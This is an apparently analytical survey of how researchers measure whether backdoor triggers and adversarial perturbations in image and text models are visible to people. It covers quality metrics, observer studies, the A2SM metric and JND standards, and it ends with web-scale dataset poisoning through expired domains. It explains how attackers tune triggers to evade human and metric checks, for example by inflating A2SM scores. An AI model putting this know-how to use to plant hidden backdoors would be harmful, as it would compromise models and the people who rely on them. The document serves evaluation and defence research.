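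Taken with *Hide and Seek*, these studies suggest that the common scores work well for comparing the strength of alterations of the same kind, but poorly for comparing alterations of different kinds. For example, PSNR can help determine whether a new noise trigger is fainter than an old one, but comparing a noise trigger with a sticker requires human judges.

### The conflict with published claims of stealth

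In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues inferred from quality scores that most attacks are stealthy, but in *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues found that people notice most attacks.

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. A small patch may hardly change a quality score. Liu and colleagues measured an average SSIM of 0.953 for the BadNets square, close to the 0.957 for two noise attacks. But participants who could see the original image flagged patches in 93% of cases and evasion noise in 62%. BackdoorBench had no observers, so its result cannot contradict the participant results on what people notice.

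The detection rates also may not apply directly to BackdoorBench. The two studies cover only partly overlapping sets of attacks, and Wu and colleagues include some newer ones. Liu and colleagues' averages mix backdoor and evasion attacks. Their participants saw enlarged images and knew to look for alterations, and when the original was available, nine in ten pairs differed. Someone scrolling through thousands of mostly clean training images for another purpose would surely miss more.

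The human results are harder to reconcile with the published cut-offs. The watermark patch has a mean LPIPS of 0.122, the highest of all 23 settings, and participants who had the original image detected it 98.7% of the time. The square, at 0.072, was no harder to detect. All of the attacks score below the limit of 0.5 that Abad and colleagues applied, and below the 0.287 that their own alternative triggers reached, so the limit cannot separate visible triggers from invisible ones in this study. Laidlaw and colleagues also use 0.5 as an LPIPS bound, for attacks on CIFAR-10, but their version of LPIPS leaves out the learned weights and takes a square root, so their bound does not support a limit of 0.5 on the usual scale.

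LPIPS values from different papers are not always comparable, but here the scales look similar for the ordinary triggers. For the BadNets square, WaNet and the Hello Kitty blend, Abad and colleagues' figures on CIFAR-10 are within a factor of three of the averages in *Hide and Seek*. The figures differ much more for noise limited to 8 levels per pixel. Abad and colleagues report an LPIPS of about 0.13 and an SSIM of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, whereas six evasion attacks with the same limit averaged 0.005 to 0.011 on LPIPS and 0.93 to 0.96 on SSIM. This adds to the suspicion that the alternative triggers' scores were computed differently in some way.

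Those six evasion attacks had a PSNR between 30.4 and 32.8 dB, within the range of 26 to 34 dB that Lin and colleagues took from earlier "invisible" attacks. They belong to the group of nine that participants flagged 62.0% of the time when shown the original, an average pulled down by CW, which participants caught in only 23.3% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that a change of 8 levels across the picture is too strong to go unnoticed. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, people began to see one type of noise on the panda at about 4 levels. Someone looking at a busy photograph without the original may still miss noise at 30 dB, but that PSNR alone doesn't show that the noise is invisible.

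No one appears to have replicated *Hide and Seek*, and its attacks date from 2021 or earlier. The closest later test is in *Sneaky Spikes*, which selected its triggers by SSIM, yet how well people spotted three of the four types still depended on position and colour. The study was small and used event-camera data, so it can't confirm or correct the detection rates that Liu and colleagues found.

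## Why have tests with human observers not become the standard?

The obvious way to find out whether people notice a trigger is to show it to them and ask. Liu and colleagues call user-based evaluation the "golden standard" for claims of stealth. They would accept an image-quality score instead only for noise spread over the whole picture. Yet in 2022 they knew of very few attack papers that had used human evaluators.

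Researchers who test people mostly design their own tests, and they use the name "fooling rate" for different measurements. Every new trigger also needs a new test, and it takes far more data to show that people don't see a trigger than to show that they do.

### The WaNet inspection test

Nguyen and Tran randomly chose 25 pictures from a German traffic-sign dataset, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They explained to 40 people how the attack worked and what its characteristics were, then asked them whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers. They tested four older kinds of trigger in the same way. The fooling rate is the percentage of wrong answers:

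| Trigger | Triggered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blending | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| ReFool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The comparison between attacks is convincing, because the task was the same for all five and WaNet's overall rate is more than three times the next highest. But Nguyen and Tran's remark that 38.6% is "not far away" from the 50% expected from random selection is misleading. People would have a fooling rate of 50% on triggered images if they called half of all pictures fake, but these participants called only 17.4% of the clean pictures fake. They called 61.4% of the warped pictures fake. If they had been unable to see the warp, they would have called only about 17.4% of those fake too, and the fooling rate would have been about 83%.

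The two pictures that participants caught most often showed a circular sign that was not entirely round and a sign whose right edge was slightly curved. Nguyen and Tran point out that real signs can look like this, but few in the dataset do.

Liu and colleagues followed WaNet's original settings, but their participants flagged at most 32.6% of the warped images. Differences between the tests could explain this. Nguyen and Tran briefed people on the specific attack, and their 50 pictures included the original of every warped one, so an observant participant could compare the two. They also used only traffic signs, whose regular outlines make bending easier to see, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged over six datasets. Both figures are correct, but a paper that quoted only one as WaNet's detection rate would mislead its readers.

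### Other papers, other tasks

In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hide a trigger in pictures that an image generator makes to enlarge a small training set. They say their human test follows the WaNet protocol, but the task is different. Participants had to pick out one poisoned picture shown with four clean ones. The fooling rate is the percentage of groups in which they picked the wrong picture, so random guessing gives 80% on average. The rates were 80.78% on CIFAR-10, 80.43% on ImageNet pictures and 79.45% on photographs of cars.

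*Sneaky Spikes* reports an event-camera study in which participants tried to pick the right image from groups of four. On average, 50.6% found a patch that stayed still, 73.3% found one that moved, and 84% found the "smart" trigger, a patch whose position and colour an algorithm chooses. The "dynamic" trigger is generated separately for each input. At one strength, 4% of participants found it, and at ten times that strength, 96% did.

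| | Nguyen and Tran | Xiang and colleagues | *Sneaky Spikes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Say whether each image is genuine | Pick the poisoned image out of five | Pick the altered image out of four |
| People | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Images | 25 clean and 25 triggered per attack | 200 groups of five per dataset | Groups of four, number not stated |
| Briefing | On the attack being tested | On typical backdoor triggers | Not stated |
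| Time allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reported result | Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Right answers |
| Chance level | 50%, according to the paper | 80% | 25% |
| Statistics | Percentages only | Claims to match chance, but names no test | Percentages only |

*Megatron* (2024), which attacks a type of image classifier called a vision transformer, adds two more test designs. Volunteers rated the similarity of a clean picture and its poisoned version from 1 to 5, and more than half of the poisoned pictures scored above 4.9. In a separate test, they saw such a pair side by side and had to pick the malicious picture, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

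Even papers that use the same task may score it in opposite ways. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), which concerns triggers in text, also has people pick one sample out of five, but it reports how often they were right. If nobody could find the trigger, guessing would therefore give a score of about 20% there and about 80% in the test by Xiang and colleagues.

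### How the task changes the fooling rate

Suppose that people really see a certain trigger in 40 out of 100 trials and guess in the other 60. If they have to choose between two pictures, half of the guesses will be wrong, which gives a fooling rate of 30%. If they have to choose among five, four fifths of the guesses will be wrong and the fooling rate will be 48%. In general, if people see the trigger in a share $s$ of trials and choose among $m$ pictures, the fooling rate is

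$$F=(1-s)\,\frac{m-1}{m}$$

The trigger and the observers' eyesight are the same in both tasks, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would think one trigger was much better hidden.

WaNet's figures need a different conversion because participants judged one picture at a time, so their answers also depended on how willing they were to call a picture fake. The sensitivity index $d'$ separates this willingness from the ability to tell the pictures apart, and WaNet's rates give a $d'$ of about 1.2. If the index's assumptions hold, the same people would have a fooling rate of about 19% when choosing between two pictures and 43% when choosing among five. The tests therefore suggest that the trigger by Xiang and colleagues is harder to see than WaNet's, but their 80% should be compared with roughly 43% rather than 28% or 38.6%. Even this comparison assumes that different people looking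 at different pictures would have done equally well.

### What a result at chance level shows

A statistical test measures how surprising the answers would be if everybody were guessing. If they would not be very surprising, the researcher cannot rule out guessing, but the reason may only be that there were too few answers.

Suppose 25 people each try once to pick the picture with the trigger out of four. Guessing would give about six right answers, and at least 11 people must be right for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If people see the trigger one time in five and otherwise guess, each has a 40% chance of being right. The test would still fail to reach significance about 59% of the time, and a researcher who took that failure as proof of invisibility would be wrong.

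*Sneaky Spikes* concludes that people cannot detect the dynamic trigger at the strength where one of 25 participants (4%) found it. With a 25% chance of guessing correctly, about six should have found it. If people guessed independently and evenly, a result this low would occur less than 1% of the time. Even an invisible trigger should do no worse than chance, so something else probably drew people away from the right picture. One of the clean pictures may have looked odd and most participants chose it, or they may have been free not to choose. The result suggests that the trigger was hard to see, but also that 25% was not the true chance level. Showing many different groups of pictures would reduce the effect of a single odd one.

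Xiang and colleagues have much more data. Their percentages fit 4,000 answers per dataset, the number 20 people would give if each judged all 200 groups. They call the results "statistically indistinguishable" from guessing, and a simple calculation supports this. For the car photographs, it gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78.2% to 80.7% for the fooling rate, which includes the 80% expected from guessing. The true interval is somewhat wider, because answers from the same person or about the same picture are not independent.

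However, some of the pictures could be easy to spot and the result could still fall within the same interval. If the trigger were obvious to everybody in four of the 200 groups and invisible in the rest, the fooling rate would be 78.4%. An inspector who found four altered photographs with the same flaw would have good reason to distrust the dataset. *Megatron* helps with this problem by reporting its results for each picture. Volunteers identified about half of its poisoned pictures less than 48% of the time, which the paper compares to random guessing, but that figure alone does not show how often they identified the other half.

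To support a claim of invisibility, a researcher could decide beforehand how much detection would be acceptable, then collect enough answers to show that the true rate is below that limit. In the car test, the lower end of the interval on the fooling rate, 78.2%, corresponds to people actually seeing the trigger in a little over 2% of trials. With the same reservation about independence, the data can support the claim that people see the trigger at most about 2% of the time in this test, but not the claim that they cannot see it.

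The results of a test with human observers apply only to the conditions of that test. Xiang and colleagues described typical triggers to their participants, while Nguyen and Tran explained the attack itself. People who knew exactly how the generated pictures had been altered might spot the changes more often. On the other hand, participants in all these tests knew they were likely to see an altered picture, which an ordinary inspector does not know.

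*SteganoBackdoor* (2025) ran a test closer to a real audit, again with text. Six PhD students had unlimited time to examine 100 short texts, one of which was poisoned. They had read the paper, but nobody told them whether any of the texts were poisoned. Two of the six found the poisoned one. The paper draws no conclusion, because six people are too few and one poisoned text in a hundred is still unrealistically many. With a realistic share, participants would have to read thousands of clean items for each altered one.

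### What a test costs

Liu and colleagues needed approval from the University of Kansas's ethics reviewers for their user studies. Their trial on Mechanical Turk failed, and collecting the answers then took six weeks.

The participants' time was a small part of this effort. The study has about 1,300 answers per attack setting, or 66 questionnaires of 20 questions. If each questionnaire took 91 seconds, the median for the version with originals, adding one more attack would take less than two hours of participants' time in total. Getting approval and finding people who will look carefully is harder. The 1,300 answers are also split across six datasets and three viewing conditions, with about 73 for each combination. At that sample size, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

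Researchers must also repeat the test whenever they change a trigger. WaNet has two main settings, the strength of the warp and how finely it varies across the picture. Nguyen and Tran tried several values of each and describe the effect as almost invisible below certain limits, but they report an observer test only for the finished attack. A program can compute PSNR for every combination in seconds. It can also compute a score at every step of training a trigger generator, as IU and DSBA require, which a panel of observers could not do. *Sneaky Spikes* gives time and expense as common reasons for using metrics instead of people.

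A shared protocol would remove some of these obstacles. If researchers agreed on the task, briefing, image size and viewing time, they would not have to design a new test for each paper, and ethics committees could review a familiar plan. Researchers could also include the same few reference triggers in every test, much as Nguyen and Tran tested older attacks alongside their own. If one group of participants found a standard faint pattern far more often than other groups did, readers could allow for that difference.

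Even with a standard protocol, researchers would have to recruit people for every new attack. The protocol would also need more than one condition, because people notice different things when they have the original beside them, and each extra condition needs more answers.

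## Can a metric be built for barely visible changes?

In 2019, Fezza and colleagues published their rated images and called for new metrics designed for adversarial perturbations. Liu, Zhou and colleagues have since built one called A2SM (attention-based adversarial stealthiness assessment model), a neural network trained on people's ratings of more than 10,000 altered pictures. It predicts these ratings considerably better than PSNR, but it is less clear whether it measures the visibility of very faint changes or would work on triggers. Vision scientists and image-compression engineers have other ways to measure what people can only just see, and these avoid some of A2SM's problems.

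### Rating changes that people miss

A2SM covers only attacks that try to keep every pixel close to its original value. Liu, Zhou and colleagues leave out attacks that make an obvious but plausible change, such as adding glasses to a face, because those need a different kind of test. They also take the attacker's point of view and assume the original picture is available.

One argument against PSNR uses two altered copies of the same photograph. FGSM added noise of up to about 10 levels per pixel to one copy, and GUAP, an attack that can move pixels as well as change their values, distorted the other.

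| | PSNR (dB) | Average rating | A2SM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, added noise | 28.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| GUAP, moved pixels | 27.36 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Higher is better in every column, so PSNR gives the better score to the copy that people rate as worse. This agrees with other experiments on shifts and warps. But both changes are more than barely visible, because on the rating scale 0.33 means "annoying" and 0.58 "slightly annoying".

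The usual five-grade scale puts every change that viewers miss into a single grade, so Liu, Zhou and colleagues extended it. Observers looked at the original and the altered picture side by side for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they rated how annoying it was. If they didn't, they could open a map of the differences and amplify it, from 5 times up to 20, until something appeared.

| Observer's judgement | Score |
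|---|---|
| Nothing visible, even in the 20× map | 100 |
| Visible only in the 20× map | 95 |
| Visible from the 15× map | 90 |
| Visible from the 10× map | 85 |
| Visible from the 5× map | 80 |
| Visible in the picture, but not annoying | 60 to 79 |
| Slightly annoying | 40 to 59 |
| Annoying | 20 to 39 |
| Very annoying | 0 to 19 |

The map is in greyscale. It weights the three colours as $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$, because people are more sensitive to changes in green than in red or blue. Liu, Zhou and colleagues divided the final scores by 100.

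To build their dataset, APSD, they resized 400 photographs with a mixture of smooth and textured areas to 512 × 512 pixels. They altered each one with 12 evasion attacks, most at several strengths, for a total of 36 settings. They kept only the altered pictures that fooled the target classifier, which left 10,586 pairs of original and altered pictures. Sixty people aged 22 to 30 rated the pairs in a laboratory, 15 people per pair, from a distance of about four times the picture's height. At that distance there are about 36 pixels per degree of vision, so the observers saw finer detail than television viewers would under the ITU's standard.

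The new steps for unnoticed changes are 0.05 apart, but for most pairs the 95% confidence interval of the average rating was between 0.08 and 0.18 wide. A single picture's score is therefore often too imprecise to place it on one step, though the ratings can still separate attacks when averaged over many pictures.

The printed rule for removing outliers is also strange. If a picture's $N=15$ ratings have mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the rule discards every rating outside

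$$\bar\mu\pm1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This is a confidence interval for the mean, which is much narrower than the spread of individual ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 9 of the 15 would fall outside it. Suppose 12 observers miss a change and give the picture 85, while three notice it and give 65. The rule drops the three low ratings, and the picture scores 85. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden should worry most about the three observers who noticed. If a fourth observer also gave the picture 65, the rule would discard all 15 ratings, so Liu, Zhou and colleagues may have used a somewhat different rule from the one they printed.

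### How A2SM computes a score

A2SM works in three stages. The first passes both pictures through the early layers of two networks that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. One is ResNet50, which responds to local details such as edges and textures. The other is a vision transformer, which splits a picture into small squares and relates each square to all the others, so its responses also reflect the picture as a whole. Liu, Zhou and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained only the later parts of A2SM.

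The next stage combines the two sets of responses. It first adjusts the local ones for small misalignments, because some attacks shift edges slightly. It then subtracts the original's responses from those of the altered picture to get a map of feature differences. Two attention modules, network components that learn how much weight to give each part of their input, modify this map. One gives more weight to places where the difference is large relative to the rest of the picture. The other uses the original to find the important parts of the scene, on the theory that damage there annoys people more.

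Finally, the network predicts a score $S_{ij}$ and a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position in the map, and takes the weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}A_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}}$$

Unlike PSNR, A2SM can in principle give little weight to a large untouched area. In examples from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the weights cover the whole picture when the change is faint and concentrate on the worst regions when it is obvious.

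### Where the accuracy comes from

Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained A2SM on 60% of the photographs, chose its settings using another 20%, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They report the rank correlation between its scores and the average ratings, and also the linear correlation, which is highest when the scores and ratings lie on a straight line. GMSD is a full-reference metric that compares edges, and AHIQ is an earlier neural network that also combines a vision transformer with local features.

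| Metric | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 0.292 | 0.657 |
| $L_2$ | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| GMSD | 0.790 | 0.889 |
| PSNR | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| AHIQ, not retrained | 0.453 | 0.457 |
| AHIQ, retrained on APSD | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| A2SM | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Liu, Zhou and colleagues call PSNR the best existing metric overall, although GMSD has a slightly higher rank correlation. The linear column puts the older metrics at a disadvantage because Liu, Zhou and colleagues only rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Researchers usually fit a curve to each metric before computing this correlation, as Wang and colleagues did for SSIM. $L_2$ and PSNR contain the same information about pictures of equal size, but their linear correlations are 0.741 and 0.879, only because PSNR uses a logarithm.

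Even by rank correlation, A2SM is well ahead of PSNR. But training AHIQ on the same ratings raised its rank correlation from 0.457 to within 0.006 of A2SM's. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues removed both attention modules from A2SM, its rank correlation fell only from 0.978 to 0.970. The dataset, APSD, therefore matters far more than the design of the network and is probably the more useful part of this work.

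The test photographs were new to A2SM, but all 12 attacks appear in both the training and the test pictures, mostly at the same strengths. A network could do well by recognising the pattern of a particular attack and giving the rating that such pictures usually get. It has to be tested on other kinds of change to show whether it has learned something more general. Liu, Zhou and colleagues came closest to doing this when they trained A2SM on one dataset and tested it on another. The table gives rank correlations.

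| A2SM trained on | Tested on | A2SM | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APSD | APSD | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.827 |
| TID2013 | APSD | 0.875 | 0.885 | 0.827 |
| APSD | LIVE | 0.892 | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| APSD | CSIQ | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.865 |
| APSD | TID2013 | 0.728 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| APSD | PIPAL | 0.531 | 0.255 | 0.340 |

When A2SM is trained on ordinary distortions, it rates adversarial perturbations no more accurately than PSNR does. When trained on adversarial perturbations, it beats PSNR on the four datasets of ordinary distortions, but it only about matches SSIM on two of them and is clearly worse than SSIM on LIVE. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that each kind of distortion needs its own dataset. If they are right, A2SM can't be expected to rate triggers accurately until someone collects ratings of triggers.

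### What the amplified maps measure

For the faintest changes, observers judge a map of the differences instead of the picture, so they can't see the background that might have hidden a change. Suppose an attacker adds the same faint noise to pictures of a clear sky and of gravel, and an observer misses both within five seconds. The two maps look alike, so both pictures get the same score. Yet someone who looked for longer or leaned closer would be much more likely to find the noise in the sky.

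The scores from 80 to 100 therefore measure something closer to pixel difference than to visibility. Liu, Zhou and colleagues defend the maps as a substitute for enlarging every pixel and comparing its colour with the original. They reason that any distortion, including a shift, changes some pixel values, and that people see a large enough change as a change of colour. The maps give a consistent ranking of changes that people can't see, but people might not begin to see those changes in the same order if viewing conditions improved. The researchers also chose the spacing themselves, and no experiment showed that the step from 5× to 10× matters as much to an observer as the step from 10× to 15×.

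The published correlations don't show whether A2SM does well in this range, because they cover the whole scale, from very annoying to invisible. A metric can have a high correlation by separating obvious changes from faint ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues give no separate correlation for the pictures rated 0.8 or above, which motivated the new scale. Most of those pictures came from two attacks, CW and the weakest setting of FGSM.

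### From perturbations to triggers

Some attacks in APSD resemble triggers. GUAP moves pixels, as WaNet does, and another attack changes square blocks. But APSD contains no stickers, colour filters or blended cartoons, and its images are much larger than the 32 × 32 images common in backdoor research. It also doesn't show how well inspectors notice changes when they don't have the original image.

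A2SM could miss small patches because it scores a test picture by averaging its predictions for 15 randomly placed crops of 224 × 224 pixels. If somebody enlarged a 32 × 32 picture to APSD's 512 × 512, a 3 × 3 square in the corner would become 48 pixels wide. A random crop would overlap it only 2.8% of the time, and all 15 crops would miss it about two times in three. A2SM would then be comparing identical crops and would detect no change. Shrinking the whole picture to 224 × 224 instead would avoid this problem, but it would also blur fine noise.

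Liu, Zhou and colleagues note that attacks on object detectors concentrate their changes on particular objects, and they doubt that rating criteria designed for whole pictures would suit such attacks. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) similarly argues that root-mean-square error, a measure of pixel error, does not properly reflect damage concentrated in small areas. In that study, 775 people gave 39,680 ratings to pairs of clean and altered pictures, and they rated perturbations concentrated in small areas worse than those that spread one pattern across every picture.

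A2SM scores are also easy to inflate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues took pictures that FGSM had altered and added a second, nearly invisible perturbation designed to raise their A2SM scores. The scores rose by an average of 0.09 to 0.20, depending on how badly FGSM had damaged the pictures, and 0.20 is a full grade on the visible part of the scale. They conclude that attackers should use A2SM only to evaluate their changes, not to generate them. Even then, the score means little if an attacker has tuned the changes against A2SM or a similar network.

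There is little sign that other researchers have adopted A2SM. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality scores, including PSNR, LPIPS and FID, but not A2SM. It argues that no single model of perception should dominate, because the scores can conflict and attackers can optimise against them. Reporting nine scores makes it harder to pick a flattering one, but it doesn't show which of them matches human judgement.

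*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses ratings to measure a different property, whether an attack on a real object such as a vehicle looks natural. It also trains an algorithm to predict the ratings, so that researchers don't have to recruit new participants for every attack. A measure like this would suit a sticker or a pair of glasses better than A2SM does, but it too would need ratings of the kinds of change it is used on.

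### Just noticeable differences

Vision scientists measure the visibility of faint changes by how often people detect them, rather than how annoying people find them. In the simplest version, called a forced choice, an observer must say which of two pictures has the change, so the result doesn't depend on how readily they call a picture suspicious.

The ISO standard *Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation* (2015) defines one just noticeable difference (JND) as a change for which people choose correctly 75% of the time. Some of those correct answers are guesses, so one JND corresponds to a detection rate of 50%.

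ISO's *Information technology — JPEG AIC Assessment of image coding* (2026) extends this to a continuous scale. Like signal detection theory, it assumes that observers' impressions follow bell curves. The probability of a correct choice is then

$$p(d)=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\,d\right)$$

where $d$ is the size of the change in JND, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The detection rates below correct for guessing, using $2p-1$.

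| Change in JND | Correct choices | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 26% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% |

A change of 0.1 JND and one of 0.5 JND would probably both count as "imperceptible" on the five-grade scale, yet people detect the larger one about five times as often. The unit also has a direct meaning for anyone who wants to hide or find a change, because it can be converted into the share of observers who detect it. An A2SM score of 0.85 can't be converted in this way.

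### Standards for nearly lossless images

The 2015 standard exists because some devices compress the picture on its way to the screen, and their makers want to be sure that nobody will notice the compression. Observers either compare still pictures or watch a display that alternates between the compressed picture and its original, so that any difference shows up as flicker. A compression method counts as visually lossless if the results meet a level fixed in advance. ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2021.

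People are extremely sensitive to small differences when two images flicker back and forth. A faint warp that is hard to find when the pictures are side by side would make the outlines of objects jump. The test is therefore much stricter than an inspection by someone who has no original or only glances at it. Cloudinary, a company that compresses and delivers images, points out that the test also gives only a pass or fail. Two triggers that both fail could differ greatly in visibility, and the test wouldn't rank them.

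The 2026 standard produces a ranking. Observers see two compressed versions of the same picture and say which differs more from the original. In four fifths of the comparisons, the software makes the differences easier to see by alternating both versions with the original, showing each for a tenth of a second. It can also double the size of the pictures and the strength of the changes. The pictures disappear after eight seconds, and observers have three more seconds to say which one flickered more. In the remaining comparisons, the software doesn't enhance the differences, and observers press a button to see the original in place of both versions.

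Boosting reveals small differences but also exaggerates them. A statistical model corrects for this by fitting the answers from boosted and unboosted comparisons together and expressing the results in JND under normal viewing. APSD has no such correction and turns the amplification directly into a score. The standard also amplifies the change within the picture, where textures can still mask it, instead of showing the differences alone.

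This precision requires many answers. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) used this method to study JPEG AI, a format that compresses pictures with neural networks. The study collected 96,200 answers from 459 people about 50 compressed images, or roughly 1,900 per image, compared with 15 ratings per pair in APSD.

ISO limits the standard to compression and warns that the bell-curve model may not suit other uses. The model assumes that observers' impressions vary equally for every picture, which is reasonable for similar kinds of compression damage but might fail for a mixture of stickers, filters and warps. The procedure for screening out careless observers also relies on knowing which of two versions has the stronger damage. This is clear for one blended cartoon at two blending ratios, but not for a warp compared with a sticker.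 Doubling the pixel differences of a warp would also leave ghostly edges that the original trigger never had, rather than produce a stronger warp.

These measurements could serve as training data for a metric. The JPEG committee requested one in its *Final Call for Proposals for Objective Image Quality Assessment (AIC-4)* (2025), which asks for a program that estimates, in JND, the difference between an original picture and a high-quality compressed copy. The committee has published example pictures with measured scores and planned a first working draft for April 2026. Such a metric would cover the faint range that attackers care about, but it would be designed for compression damage. As with A2SM, it would be unclear how well it worked on kinds of changes absent from its training data.

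### Maps of where people see a change

A visibility metric estimates the probability that a person will detect a difference at each location in a picture, whereas a quality metric gives the whole picture one number. Wolski, Giunchi and colleagues (2018) compared several visibility metrics and trained a new one in *Dataset and metrics for predicting local visible differences*. One of the older metrics, HDR-VDP, models the early stages of human vision, including adaptation to brightness, sensitivity to patterns of different widths, and masking.

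Wolski and colleagues showed 15 to 20 people an original and a distorted picture side by side and asked them to paint over every difference they saw. The researchers collected these markings for 296 pairs and added 261 pairs from TID2013, chosen because the distortion was visible either everywhere or nowhere. Most of the distortions came from computer graphics, such as shadows detached from their objects, and many affected only part of the picture.

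An unmarked spot doesn't prove that the change there was invisible, since the observer may never have looked at it. In one picture, a car had visible damage and a corner of the scene had a patch of noise that was also easy to see. Very few people marked the noise, because they were looking at the car. Wolski and colleagues therefore separated the probability of attending to a place, $p_{\text{att}}$, from the probability of detecting the change once one attends to it, $p_{\text{det}}$. Apart from a small allowance for mistakes, the probability that $k$ out of $N$ observers mark a place is

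$$P(k)=\binom{N}{k}\left(p_{\text{att}}\,p_{\text{det}}\right)^k\left(1-p_{\text{att}}\,p_{\text{det}}\right)^{N-k}$$

They estimated $p_{\text{att}}$ from places where the pixels differed so much that anyone who looked would see the difference. If 10 out of 20 people marked a place in one group of computer-generated pictures, $p_{\text{det}}$ could be from about 0.5 to 1. In a group of smaller, compressed photographs, which people could search more thoroughly, the same result meant a $p_{\text{det}}$ of about 0.55.

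A small sticker used as a trigger in the corner of a large photograph may escape most people who skim a dataset, yet be obvious to anyone who looks at that corner. A faint noise pattern may escape just as many people even if they stare at it. Ordinary detection rates don't distinguish between these two triggers.

Wolski and colleagues also showed how to turn a simple difference score into a visibility metric. If $D$ is the difference at some location, they convert it with

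$$p_{\text{det}}=1-\exp\left(\ln(0.5)\left(\frac{D}{t}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $t$ is the difference at which half of the people detect the change and $\beta$ sets how sharply detection rises around that point. They fitted both values to the painted maps, and did the same for SSIM's local scores and several other metrics. Their new neural network did best, followed by retrained versions of HDR-VDP and Butteraugli, a program that Google uses to control JPEG compression. Before retraining, the visibility metrics tended to predict that people would see changes that they actually missed.

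In a separate test, 10 people tried to pick the compressed photograph out of four pictures, and the researchers found the JPEG quality setting at which each person could just do it. To predict that setting, they took the highest probability anywhere in a metric's map and found the setting at which it fell below 50%. Using the highest value avoids the averaging problem of PSNR and SSIM, much as scoring the worst window does. The new network's mean squared error was 368, a typical error of about 19 points on JPEG's 100-point quality scale, compared with about 22 points for HDR-VDP and Butteraugli. Even the best metric was therefore far from exact on a common kind of distortion, although JPEG damage was new to it. It did worst on pictures with visible bands in smooth areas.

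The closest thing to a trigger was a grid of faint grey marks that Wolski and colleagues added to photographs as a watermark. Their program lowered the strength of each mark until the network predicted that almost nobody would see it. The marks stayed stronger among rocks and city lights than in smooth areas, as expected from masking. Wolski and colleagues report that the marks were invisible beside the original photograph, but describe no formal test with observers.

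Small movements remained a problem. One pair of pictures showed a classroom rendered from two slightly different camera positions. Observers saw no difference, but most of the metrics predicted visible changes, and the new network only partly corrected for the shift. The same would probably happen with WaNet. Unlike HDR-VDP, the network also doesn't account for viewing distance or screen brightness, because the training data didn't include enough variation in either.

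### What backdoor researchers use instead

Wu, Lin, Abad, Wang, Hasan and their respective colleagues report no results in just-noticeable differences (JNDs) and no maps of detection probabilities. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions instead of using a forced choice. Other backdoor researchers may have used threshold methods, but these methods are not routine.

Some backdoor studies already collect nearly the right data. The five-picture test by Xiang and colleagues is a forced choice. Under the same bell-curve model, its result for car photographs places the trigger below about 0.1 JND on average, even at the end of the confidence interval least favourable to the attacker. Nguyen and Tran's participants achieved a $d'$ of about 1.2 on WaNet, which corresponds to about 1.3 JND.

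These conversions are rough because the participants saw different pictures, got different instructions, and never saw an altered picture next to its original, which the ISO standards require. But the conversions give the two triggers a common unit, which "80% fooled" and "28% fooled" do not.

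## Is visibility to people the right thing to measure?

A measure of visibility to people is useful only if someone looks at the images. Some researchers assume that people inspect training data and inputs, so an attacker has to hide the trigger from them. Others argue that modern datasets are too large for anyone to look through. In that case, whether a backdoor survives depends on automatic checks, which may respond to something quite different from what people notice.

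### Do people look at training data?

Turner and colleagues consider human inspection "quite likely" because a crude filter, like their ranking of images by loss, can select images for people to inspect. They expect a more sophisticated filter to strengthen the argument, since poisoned images are planted outliers. They therefore gave their poisoned images correct labels and made the trigger fainter. They raised or lowered the existing values of the corner pixels by as little as 16 levels instead of overwriting them with black and white.

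In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe how training datasets have grown from thousands of carefully chosen examples to billions of items collected automatically from the web, too many for people to check individually. Attackers who target small curated datasets often try to make changes that human annotators can't discern, but Carlini and colleagues write that attacks on uncurated datasets don't need to be hidden from people.

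Inspection can also fail because a dataset's maintainer and its users may see different pictures. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. If the content at an address has changed since the maintainer compiled the list, the user's model trains on a picture the maintainer never saw. A bright pink square would then work as well as a faint warp, because the maintainer would have seen neither. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 worth of expired web domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. Storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file lets users detect such changes, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined added these checks after they reported the problem. They knew of no real attack of this kind.

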